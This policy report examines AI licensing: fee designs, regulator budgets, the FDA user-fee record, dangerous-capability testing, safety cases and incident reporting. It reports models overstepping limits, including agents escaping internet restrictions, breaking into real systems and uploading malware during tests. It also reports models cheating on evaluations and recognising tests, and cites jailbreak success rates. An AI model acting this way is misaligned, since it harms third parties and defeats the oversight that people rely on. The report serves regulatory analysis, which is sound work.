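Proposals for AI licences give much less detail about money than older licensing laws. Britain's 1903 Act fixed the price of a driver's licence, and the NRC publishes its hourly rate. Smith wants a regulator with its own experts and enough computing power to run experiments, both of which are expensive, but does not say who should pay. A bill can leave funding to a separate budget law, but the regulator then depends on Congress approving the money every year.

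The grounds for refusal are also vague. A company can tell roughly what it has to achieve from China's pass marks, but "unacceptably dangerous" leaves almost everything to the official who decides. Congress could hardly set precise limits now, because nobody can yet measure the dangers well. But the FCC's dispute with ABC shows how officials can use a loosely worded condition, and a commerce secretary whom the president can fire at will would have less protection from political pressure than an independent commission.

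## What could a licence fee do for AI oversight?

The proposals for licensing AI leave the size of the fee open, and the right amount depends on what the fee is for. A government might want it to pay for paperwork, fund the regulator, discourage risky behaviour, or make sure there is money to compensate victims.

### Four kinds of charge

A processing charge, such as the $35 an American radio amateur pays for a licence, covers the cost of handling an application. It may put off frivolous applicants but otherwise hardly affects anyone's behaviour. It brings in too little to pay for inspections, so the regulator also needs money from taxpayers.

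Cost-recovery fees also fund the regulator's other work, and how the regulator bills licence holders affects their behaviour. A fixed annual fee gives a company no reason to be more careful, because the fee is the same either way. An hourly charge, like the one American reactor owners pay on top of their annual fee, rewards companies that submit clear applications and need little attention. But it may discourage companies from asking the regulator for advice.

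A charge for expected harm is meant to make a company pay for the risk it imposes on others. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $10 million a year, and the developer would pay that much. If it could halve the risk for less than $5 million a year, it would save money by doing so. This works only if the regulator can estimate the risk and notice when it falls. American banks that look riskier pay more for deposit insurance, but officials can draw on many past bank failures to judge that risk. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI. The money should probably go to the treasury, because a regulator funded by it would lose income whenever developers became safer.

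Governments can also require companies to carry insurance or provide other financial security, such as a refundable deposit. This money is for victims and adds nothing to the regulator's budget. American reactor owners must carry $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners must contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Insurers have a reason to inspect their customers and charge careless ones more, as they do with drivers. With frontier AI, they would have few past claims to base prices on, and the worst accidents could cost more than any insurer could pay. Compulsory insurance therefore seems better suited to smaller harms, such as an AI agent damaging another company's computers.

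People who want fees for AI mostly want them to cover the cost of regulation. Malgieri and Pasquale (2024), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, suggest that licence fees could provide much-needed money for regulators struggling to keep up with AI. ControlAI would fund its proposed regulator this way, and cites the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the model.

### What CAISI costs

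CAISI already tests frontier models, so its budget gives some idea of what oversight costs. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, with up to $10 million from Congress and the rest from a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what CAISI's British counterpart gets. It also reported that the administration had recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

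The Institute for Progress estimates that one technical expert costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 experts, even if CAISI spent nothing on computing. The institute thinks CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work, and at least $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The president's budget for 2027 requested $27 million. A more ambitious plan, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would give CAISI its own high-security computing facilities. These would cost $155–275 million to set up, and the enlarged centre would cost $67–155 million a year to run.

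Several groups have proposed $100 million a year. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls for at least that much and notes that the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute does too. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 included the same amount. Later that month, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Representative Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure in a separate CAISI bill from $20 million to $100 million, but withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI needed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act authorised no money for its new regulator and gave it only a narrow power to charge fees.

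Most of these estimates are for testing models that developers submit voluntarily. A licensing authority would also have to decide applications, inspect companies and defend its decisions in court, so $100 million could be too little.

A fee would make the regulator less dependent on Congress, which often agrees budgets late. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that funding levels for 2027 remain unsettled and that stopgap funding is due to expire on 11 December 2026.

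### Dividing the cost among developers

A regulator that recovers its whole budget from licence holders can calculate each company's share with a simple formula:

fee = regulator's budget × (company's size ÷ combined size of all licence holders)

The law has to define size. If five companies split a $100 million budget equally, each pays $20 million. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company earning $5 billion a year but 40% for one earning $50 million. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set its thresholds at these two company sizes.

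If size means revenue, every company pays the same percentage. The table compares the two methods for five invented companies with a combined revenue of $50 billion:

| Company | Annual revenue | Equal fee | Share of revenue | Scaled fee | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $25 billion | $20 million | 0.08% | $50 million | 0.2% |
| B | $12 billion | $20 million | 0.17% | $24 million | 0.2% |
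| C | $7.95 billion | $20 million | 0.25% | $15.9 million | 0.2% |
| D | $5 billion | $20 million | 0.4% | $10 million | 0.2% |
| E | $50 million | $20 million | 40% | $100,000 | 0.2% |

The scaled fee saves company E from ruin and costs company A only an extra 0.12% of its revenue. But revenue is an awkward measure for AI developers. Google earns most of its money from advertising. If the formula counted all of Google's revenue, the company would pay for much of the regulator. If it counted only revenue from AI, accountants would argue about which sales to include. A start-up that trained a dangerous model before selling anything would pay nothing.

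Measuring size by the computation used in training would cover that start-up, though companies would dispute which computation counts, as they might with a compute threshold. A regulator could also bill each developer for the hours spent testing its models and split the remaining costs among developers in proportion to their revenue, with a minimum fee.

With only five companies, fees would be unstable under any formula. If company A gave up its licence, the other four would pay 0.4% of their revenue instead of 0.2%, unless the regulator cut its budget. The regulator would therefore need a reserve or some taxpayer money.

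### What happened when drug companies began to pay

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies for reviewing new medicines. Companies had complained that reviews took too long. According to the trade association BIO (2026), the companies supported the fees on condition that they were reasonable, all the money went towards improving reviews, and the FDA committed to targets for reviewing drugs, so the FDA took on deadlines along with the money.

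A decade later, Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the results in *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), which is the source of these figures. Priority drugs are those the FDA expects to be significantly better than existing treatments. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 27 months (1993) | 14 months (2001) |
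| Median approval time, priority drugs | 21 months (1993) | 6 months (2001) |
| Staff reviewing drugs and biological products | 1,277 (1992) | 2,346 (2000) |
| Staff doing all other FDA work | 7,736 (1992) | 6,571 (2000) |
| New drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons | 3.10% (approved in the eight years before the Act) | 3.47% (approved in the eight years after) |

Reviews became much faster, but it isn't clear how much of this was due to the extra staff. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found little evidence that changes in the FDA's budget had affected delays before 1992. Some experts think the fees worked by changing the agency's incentives.

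The deadlines changed how the FDA worked. It could meet a deadline by sending the company a letter listing problems to fix, which ended that round of review without a final decision. In 1998 the FDA approved 54% of standard applications in the first round, but by 2001 it approved only 37%. For standard drugs with an entirely new active ingredient, the median approval time rose from 13 to 20 months over roughly the same period.

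Amendments in 1997 added deadlines for the FDA to meet with companies that were still developing a drug. Reviewers estimated that one comprehensive meeting could take 125 to 545 hours of staff time, including preparation, and the FDA scheduled 1,361 meetings in 2001. Reviewers skipped training, and many left. The FDA also received fewer applications than it had expected, so from 1998 to 2002 it collected $57 million less in fees than it had forecast.

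The FDA's other work also suffered. Congress did not want the fees to replace public money, so it let the FDA collect them only if the agency kept spending a minimum amount from its own budget on drug reviews. The FDA usually spent more than the minimum to be sure of meeting it. It also had to find about $250 million for pay rises that Congress had not funded. It cut staff outside drug reviews to save money, and inspected medical device makers less often.

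The evidence on safety is mixed. GAO found that the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose from 1.56% of those approved in 1993–96 to 5.34% of those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA objected that so few drugs were withdrawn in each period that chance could have a large effect. The eight-year comparison in the table is less affected by chance, and it shows only a small increase. Wolfe (2014), in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?*, cited later research that also found an increase in safety problems. About 27 of every 100 drugs approved after the Act later received a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious, or left the market for safety reasons, compared with about 21 of every 100 approved before it. These increases do not prove that faster reviews were to blame, since the FDA may also have become better at noticing side effects.

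Slow reviews also harm patients, who have to wait for better drugs. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access under the Act had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most about 56,000. On those figures the Act did much more good than harm. The balance could be less favourable for faster reviews of AI models, because the FDA can withdraw a bad drug after it has harmed some patients, while a single mistake with a frontier model might be catastrophic.

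Congress could write a fee law for AI that avoids a gap in the drug fees, which at first paid for reviewing new drugs but not for most monitoring of drugs already on sale. The National Academies found that the growth in FDA staff had gone largely into shortening review times. Congress relaxed the restriction in 2002, and the FDA then planned to spend $71 million of fee money over five years on watching for harmful effects. Frontier models change after release, so an AI regulator would need money for monitoring from the start.

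Fees did not protect the FDA from political cuts either. They now provide about 70% of its funding for drug reviews, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), but the Trump administration still cut 3,500 FDA jobs, nearly a fifth of the workforce.

### Would a fee protect the leading companies?

Guha et al. and Wheeler both objected that licensing favours established companies over newcomers. A large company can spread the cost of a licence over many customers, and if fewer competitors enter the market, it can charge more.

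Research on licensed occupations gives this argument some support. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing came with significantly higher prices in nine of the 11 studies it examined. The economists Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) compared occupations on either side of American state borders, where one state required a licence and its neighbour did not. They estimated that licensing reduced the number of people working in an occupation by 17% to 27%.

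But fees are rarely the main obstacle in these occupations. Someone who wants to cut hair in most American states must first complete at least 1,000 hours of training, which costs far more than the licence. Similarly, an AI developer might find it much harder to pay for security and safety tests, or to wait months for a decision, than to pay the fee.

Supporters of licensing reply that a law can exempt small developers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors said in July that its oversight would focus on a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Drug regulation shows that exemptions are practical. A small business can avoid the fee on its first application, and from 1997 to 2001 about 22% of applicants paid no application fee. The FDA still had to review their drugs, so somebody else had to pay for those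 reviews.

An exemption can also discourage growth if a company owes $20 million as soon as it crosses the threshold. The government could avoid this by charging the fee only on revenue above the threshold, much as people pay no income tax on the first part of their earnings.

Supporters also point out that training a frontier model costs far more than any likely fee. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that some models then in training cost about $1 billion. A fee of $20 million would add 2% to that, which would hardly stop a developer that could raise the $1 billion.

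This reply is weaker for the cheapest models that a law might cover. If a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour and runs them at 40% of their top speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. An equal fee of $20 million would add a seventh to that cost, and the proportion would grow as computing got cheaper. A scaled fee would avoid this problem and do little to entrench the leading companies, though the other licence conditions still might.

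### Paying the regulator and the auditors

A regulator that depends on licence fees has a reason to keep the companies it licenses in business. In the example above, company A provides half the budget under the scaled fee. If the regulator withdrew company A's licence, it would have to find $50 million elsewhere or lay off staff. ControlAI's plan has a similar problem, since a regulator whose job is to stop companies from building superintelligence would depend on those companies for its income.

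Drug companies influence the FDA in a more routine way. The law that authorises their fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA works out new performance goals with the industry. Patient and consumer groups also take part, but they do not pay for the staff. Even without bribery, the agency can end up concentrating on speed, which is what companies most want from it.

One simple safeguard is for the regulator to collect fees a year in advance and keep enough in reserve to survive the loss of its largest payer. Another is for Congress to set the fees and the regulator's duties itself, without promising faster decisions in return. Funding the regulator entirely from taxes would remove its dependence on the companies, but they could still lobby Congress to keep its budget small.

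Private auditors are at greater risk of capture than regulators because developers may be able to choose their auditors. Sexton warns that independent verification organizations could become "rubber stamps for industry", since the developers they audit would pay them. An auditor known for being strict might lose all its customers. This risk could soon matter even without a new law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

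An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported that factories were within the legal limits. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned an auditor to each factory in a randomly chosen group, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had some of the measurements repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, they could not tell how much of the effect was due to paying auditors from a central fund.

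An AI regulator could copy this by collecting the fees, choosing the auditors and paying them itself. The repeated measurements would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney with the same instruments, but checking an audit of a frontier model would require a second team that understood the model as well as the first team did.

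## What could a frontier developer be asked to prove?

A licence can require proof about people, an organisation or a product. Driving tests and reactor operators' exams check people. Licensing a nuclear site in Britain mostly involves checking the organisation that runs the plant, while a regulator approving a new drug judges the product. The American nuclear regulator checks all three. A frontier developer could be asked for similar kinds of proof, but it could provide much better evidence for some than for others.

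### People and organisations

The closest equivalent of a driving test would be an exam for AI engineers. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Schneier (2024) quotes a law journal article proposing that engineers hold a licence before building commercial AI products and police their own profession. Schneier saw the appeal but was not sure the idea was feasible. The exam would be hard to write because engineers have no settled body of knowledge about how to make a frontier model safe. It is also unclear who should take it, since hundreds of people may work on a model and none of them controls it the way a driver controls a car.

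A regulator could still examine the few people whose decisions matter most. It could check that whoever has the power to halt a training run knows when and how to do it. It could also run background checks on anyone able to copy the weights, as the US government does for people who handle explosives.

Proof about the organisation would be more useful, and developers could provide much of it now. Security is a good example. Belfield describes a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A developer at level 3 could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but keeping out a hostile state would take the top levels. In 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company had reached level 3. A regulator could check a developer's level by hiring a team to try to break in.

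Inspectors can also check procedures. OpenAI describes an evaluation that can block staff from using a new model internally until they know whether it behaves as intended. An inspector could ask for records showing that the evaluation came before the first use, and find out who can override a bad result. In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, though it did not consider them a significant safety problem. A licence could require every developer to look for such errors and disclose them.

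But a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model. Training can give a model abilities that nobody planned, so a regulator also needs evidence about the model itself.

### How evaluators look for dangerous capabilities

An evaluation for a dangerous capability starts with a harm, such as a cyberattack, and the tasks someone would have to do to cause it. Evaluators give the model the tools it needs and count how often it succeeds. They usually turn off its safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests, to find out what it could do if somebody got round them. They then compare the results with a threshold.

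A model meets OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, called "Critical", if it can do either of two things without human help. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Evaluators cannot always test for a harm directly. Having a model help make a real pathogen would be dangerous, so evaluators have to use substitutes, such as questions about problems that come up in a laboratory. A realistic test for hacking is easier to build, because a simulated computer network works much like a real one.

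The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds such networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model completed the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model.

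AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs (see also Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

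The result shows that the models can find their own way through a hardened network, and AISI considers it support for OpenAI's decision to rate both as Critical. Eight months earlier, the best model had completed a much easier range in fewer than a third of its attempts. The test was easier in some ways than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary customer could use either model to break into a bank, but a licensing authority could still use evidence like this.

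Evaluators also test safeguards. OpenAI tried to trick GPT-6 Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, and the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 requests would have an 83% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one request will often refuse similar ones. OpenAI also monitors high-risk users. Still, a regulator should ask how long the safeguards hold out against a determined person, as well as how many requests the model refuses.

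### Why a failed attempt proves little

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the evaluators may not have found how to get it to succeed. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to succeed elicitation, which includes rewording instructions, supplying better tools, and training the model further on similar tasks.

Chance also matters. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, its probability of failing all *n* runs is:

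(1 − *p*)^*n*

A model that succeeds 22% of the time would fail 12 runs in a row about once in 20 tries, so 12 failures out of 12 are weak evidence that the true success rate is below about a fifth. Evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row for similar evidence that the rate is below 1%. An attacker might need only one success, and runs can be cheap; the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy was $168.

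Evaluators usually limit how much computation a model can use on a task. AISI found that raising the limit changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A criminal gang or a foreign state may be willing to pay for more computation than the evaluators allowed.

Different tests can also give different impressions of the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. These results don't contradict AISI's, because the targets were different. But a licensing authority that saw only the Elite result might have been too reassured.

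Models sometimes cheat on tests, for instance by finding the answer without doing the task. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking capability, so evaluators have to read what a model did before they can trust its score. Tests can also become too easy. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, so that test can no longer show whether a later model is more dangerous. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that models are getting better at recognising tests, and models that recognise a test may behave differently than in ordinary use.

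### When the test causes the harm

Testing a dangerous model can cause harm. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the outside company that set up the test environment had mistakenly left it connected.

Forkast reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six runs and three models. Two of the three organisations affected had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. To look for others, Anthropic scanned a larger set of records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. Anthropic found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company.

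In the most harmful incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers use. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*.

The British government's testers, AISI, also had an accident while comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes a series of such actions to Mythos 5. In this case, AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

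Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but a single run could be enough to cause a serious accident. If a licence requires dangerous tests, it should also require proof that whoever runs them can contain the model. This is one of the easier things to verify, because an inspector can check before a test starts whether the test network is connected to the internet.

### What a safety case adds

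A safety case, the structured argument that British nuclear operators already have to produce, could help fill the gap left by tests. In 2024 AISI began working out what one might look like for AI. The developer starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each, so the regulator can see what the conclusion depends on.

The simplest argument is that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. AISI published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. A developer using it would have to list the ways the model could cause harm, choose tasks that represent them, and show that the model fails even when skilled people try hard to make it succeed. Someone else might still get the model to succeed where the testers could not, so the developer also has to explain why that is unlikely. It might show, for instance, that the model also fails much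 easier versions of the tasks.

OpenAI could not make this argument about hacking for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra after the Zero Energy results, so it would have to argue that its safeguards are good enough. A safety case for such a model needs at least three supporting claims: the safeguards stop most misuse, staff detect and stop the rest in time, and nobody steals the weights. The last claim matters because a thief could run the model without OpenAI's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing. If the developer published the weights, anybody could do the same. AISI has studied another safeguard for open-weight biological models, removing dangerous material from the training data. It worked, but further training could undo it.

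Belfield suggests that a developer make a safety case before a large training run, covering the capabilities it expects, its security measures and its plans for testing. Such a case is necessarily weaker than one for a model that already exists, but it might lead the developer to improve its security before there is a model to steal.

A safety case is useful only if the people judging it can tell whether it is sound. An understaffed regulator might want AI to help, but recent evidence is discouraging. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs, luck could account for much of the difference between 50% and 60%. In a November rerun, two newer models did little better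 than guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse. Comparing proposals differs from judging a safety case, but both require noticing when a plausible plan will not work. People also disagreed with the labels an estimated 23% of the time, so two competent regulators might reach different decisions about the same model.

### Where drug approval fits badly

Many proposals would put AI models through something like the approval process for new medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argue that the FDA's process works because it combines compulsory tests with the power to reject drugs. Companies run better tests because they need the results to get approval. They also have a lasting reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, since much of their future profit depends on new drugs it has yet to approve.

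The process depends on the regulator knowing what the product is, who makes it, when they test it and roughly what might go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI often does not meet these conditions.

One difficulty is defining the product. A drug is the same molecule in every packet, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of patients. But a company can change how an AI model behaves by training it a little more or connecting it to new tools. The regulator must then decide whether the changed model is a new product and whether tests of the old version still apply. The company making the change may not be the original developer, and may know much less about the model.

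The possible harms are also less familiar. Doctors know that many drugs can damage the liver, and they can measure how often it happens. AI experts can list some harms but cannot give their probabilities, and there may be others nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave with the stress tests that financial regulators used before the 2008 crisis. Those tests missed the danger because they did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

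AI risks can also spread in ways that most drug risks do not. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unsold and does little harm, but somebody could steal an unreleased AI model. Carpenter and Ezell, like Smith, therefore think that a government might need to approve large training runs or data centres as well as releases. Looser rules in one country could also undermine strict rules in another.

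Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the tests it requires. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 of them five years later.

Despite all this, Carpenter and Ezell think a government could work towards approval for AI by learning from lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, and from better tests. American drug regulation developed in much the same way. In 1906 the federal government could inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but it could not stop a company from selling a new one. It gained that power in the 1930s, and Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. The FDA also learned to use early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, where waiting for deaths would take too long. A cyber range could provide similar early evidence for AI regulation.

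Like Belfield, they see an advantage in the cost and scale of frontier training, which may keep the number of developers small and make large runs easy to notice. They also don't think a strict country must lose out to lenient ones. European drug regulators used to ask for less evidence than the FDA but became stricter over time.

Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning gradually is risky, because people might be unable to recover from the first disaster. Their objection about measurement has also become weaker for hacking since 2024, because AISI can now measure some of the relevant capabilities in realistic conditions. The objection is still strong when the worry is that a model will act against its developer's wishes in a situation nobody has tested.

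### Who should examine?

Guha and colleagues doubt that American agencies could run a licensing system for AI. Officials would have to write the criteria, judge applications, watch for violations and withdraw licences, all of which takes expertise that governments lack. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government. Standards also take time to develop. American researchers began work on automatic fingerprint matching in 1967, but the government did not collect all ten prints at every airport and visa office until 2008.

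By August 2024 the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, the first of them in 1995. These devices are much easier to judge than a frontier model because each has a particular job, such as finding tumours on a scan. But the FDA has had to deal with updates, and it has begun letting companies get approval in advance for a limited range of changes. An AI regulator could do the same, so that a developer would need a new licence to give its model a powerful new tool but not to fix a minor fault.

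The case against government examiners also depends on how many models they must examine. Guha and colleagues were considering regulatory schemes that might cover many kinds of AI. A licence for only the most capable models would need fewer examiners. AISI says it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, which suggests that a well-funded government team can do much of the examining. Government testers can also draw on secret information about real attackers. AISI consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre when it built its harder cyber ranges.

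Gillian Hadfield, a professor who helped develop the idea of licensed private auditors, makes the case for them in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). Hadfield argues that giving the government money to run the tests would not be enough, "because the tests don't exist yet", and that a market for auditing would attract people and investment to inventing them. This is a good reason to pay private companies to develop and run tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether a model is safe enough, because that decision depends on how much risk the public should accept.

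Private auditors also need access to the model and the developer's records. Guha and colleagues describe how HireVue, which sells software for choosing job applicants, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit. The company appears to have severely limited what the auditors could examine, and anyone who wanted to read their report had to sign a confidentiality agreement. A licence could require developers to give auditors full access.

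Examiners need clear standards, whoever employs them. Guha and colleagues cite research in which health inspectors looked at identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time about whether to report a major violation. It may be best for private teams to run most of the tests, while a smaller government team repeats some of them and makes the decision.

Reviewers would have to work quickly. Even after years of speeding up its reviews, the FDA took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug in 2018, according to Guha and colleagues, and researchers suspect that some of the speedup came from relying on less evidence. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model could do with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the best models would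 be able to do tasks more than four times as long by the end of a 10.1-month review, and newer models have improved faster than AISI projected.

A regulator could save time by starting its review before training ends. *Certified Safe* proposes that, during training, the regulator and the developer agree on the requirements for release and on an experiment to test each one. The developer would also estimate the model's capabilities at several points during training. Most of the preparation would then be done when the model was ready, though examiners would still need time to test the finished version. AISI published its Zero Energy results after OpenAI had released both of the models that passed.

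### One training run and one release

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^27 operations and then sell access to it through a website. *Certified Safe* would have it apply for "Training Authorization" first. The application might look like this:

| What the developer has to show | How an examiner could check | Can anyone verify it now? |
|---|---|---|
| The size, place and dates of the run | Compare the plan with the data centre's records | Yes |
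| Named staff can stop the run at any time | Hold an unannounced drill | Yes |
| Test environments are cut off from the internet | Inspect and probe the network | Yes |
| Outsiders and employees cannot steal the weights | Hire a team to try | Partly, because a state might succeed where the team failed |
| The model will have roughly the capabilities the developer predicts | Compare predictions with tests at set points during training | Partly, and only as training goes on |
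| The model will not be dangerous while it is still in training | Test it at the same points | No, though tests may reveal some dangers |

A regulator could reasonably approve this run if the developer passed the first four checks and agreed to pause whenever a test showed the model to be much more capable than the developer had predicted. Approval would mean the developer had taken sensible precautions, but the regulator would still know little about the model the run would produce.

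The developer would need to prove different things before the release:

| What the developer has to show | How an examiner could check | Can anyone verify it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers will get the model that examiners tested | Compare the files, tools and settings | Yes, if inspectors have access |
| The developer has reported the model's hacking ability accurately | Repeat the tests with safeguards off | Yes if the model succeeds, only partly if it fails |
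| The model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon | Use substitute tasks | Partly |
| The safeguards prevent serious misuse | Pay skilled people to try to defeat them | Partly, because somebody may find a new method later |
| Later updates will not make the model more dangerous | Agree which changes need new tests | Partly |
| The model will follow its developer's intentions in situations nobody has tested | No reliable method exists | No |

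Now suppose the model solves a range like Zero Energy in all 12 runs. The developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable of a serious cyberattack, so its safety case must rely on the safeguards and on keeping the weights secret. The regulator could allow a limited release to organisations it had checked, and give outside testers a fixed period, perhaps two months, to try to defeat the safeguards before everyone else got access. *Certified Safe* would record such limits on a "model deployment card". OpenAI also first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, but planned to extend access to all paying ChatGPT customers within days.

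## What would reporting let a regulator see?

Examiners may have a model for a few weeks, but its developer works on it for months before release and keeps changing it afterwards. A regulator learns what happens outside those weeks mostly from the developer's reports, and how it can respond depends on when the reports arrive.

### When reports arrive

An authority notified before a large training run would learn who is training the model, where, and on what scale. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the Commerce Department of training runs above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If a notice arrives only as the run begins, the authority has little time, because a developer running 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of their top speed could finish 10^26 operations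 in about a month. The authority could inspect the data centre's security in that time, but nobody could yet tell it what the model would be able to do.

Reports during training can include test scores that might justify a pause, and they should also cover strange behaviour. In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training got round the limits on their internet access. Two months later, other OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems.

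A pre-release report covers the finished model's capabilities and safeguards. If the regulator receives it some weeks before release, it can ask for more tests or a delay. California lets developers publish the report on the day of release, which is too late for the regulator to do this, but outsiders can still compare the report with the company's promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this for OpenAI's Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

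An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, but the authority can still warn other developers who use the same software, help victims work out what happened and, if it has the power, tell the developer to stop a test. These steps are much more useful on the first day than on the fifteenth.

Regular reports on security and internal use are the slowest kind, but they can cover models that a company never releases. California requires large developers to send its emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A regulator could use regular reports to spot a rise in attempts to steal model weights. These reports would be little help in an emergency, since a problem could be almost three months old before anyone in government read about it.

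### Duties that exist without a licence

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. It follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims.

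A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" under SB 53:

- someone gets at a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage) results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

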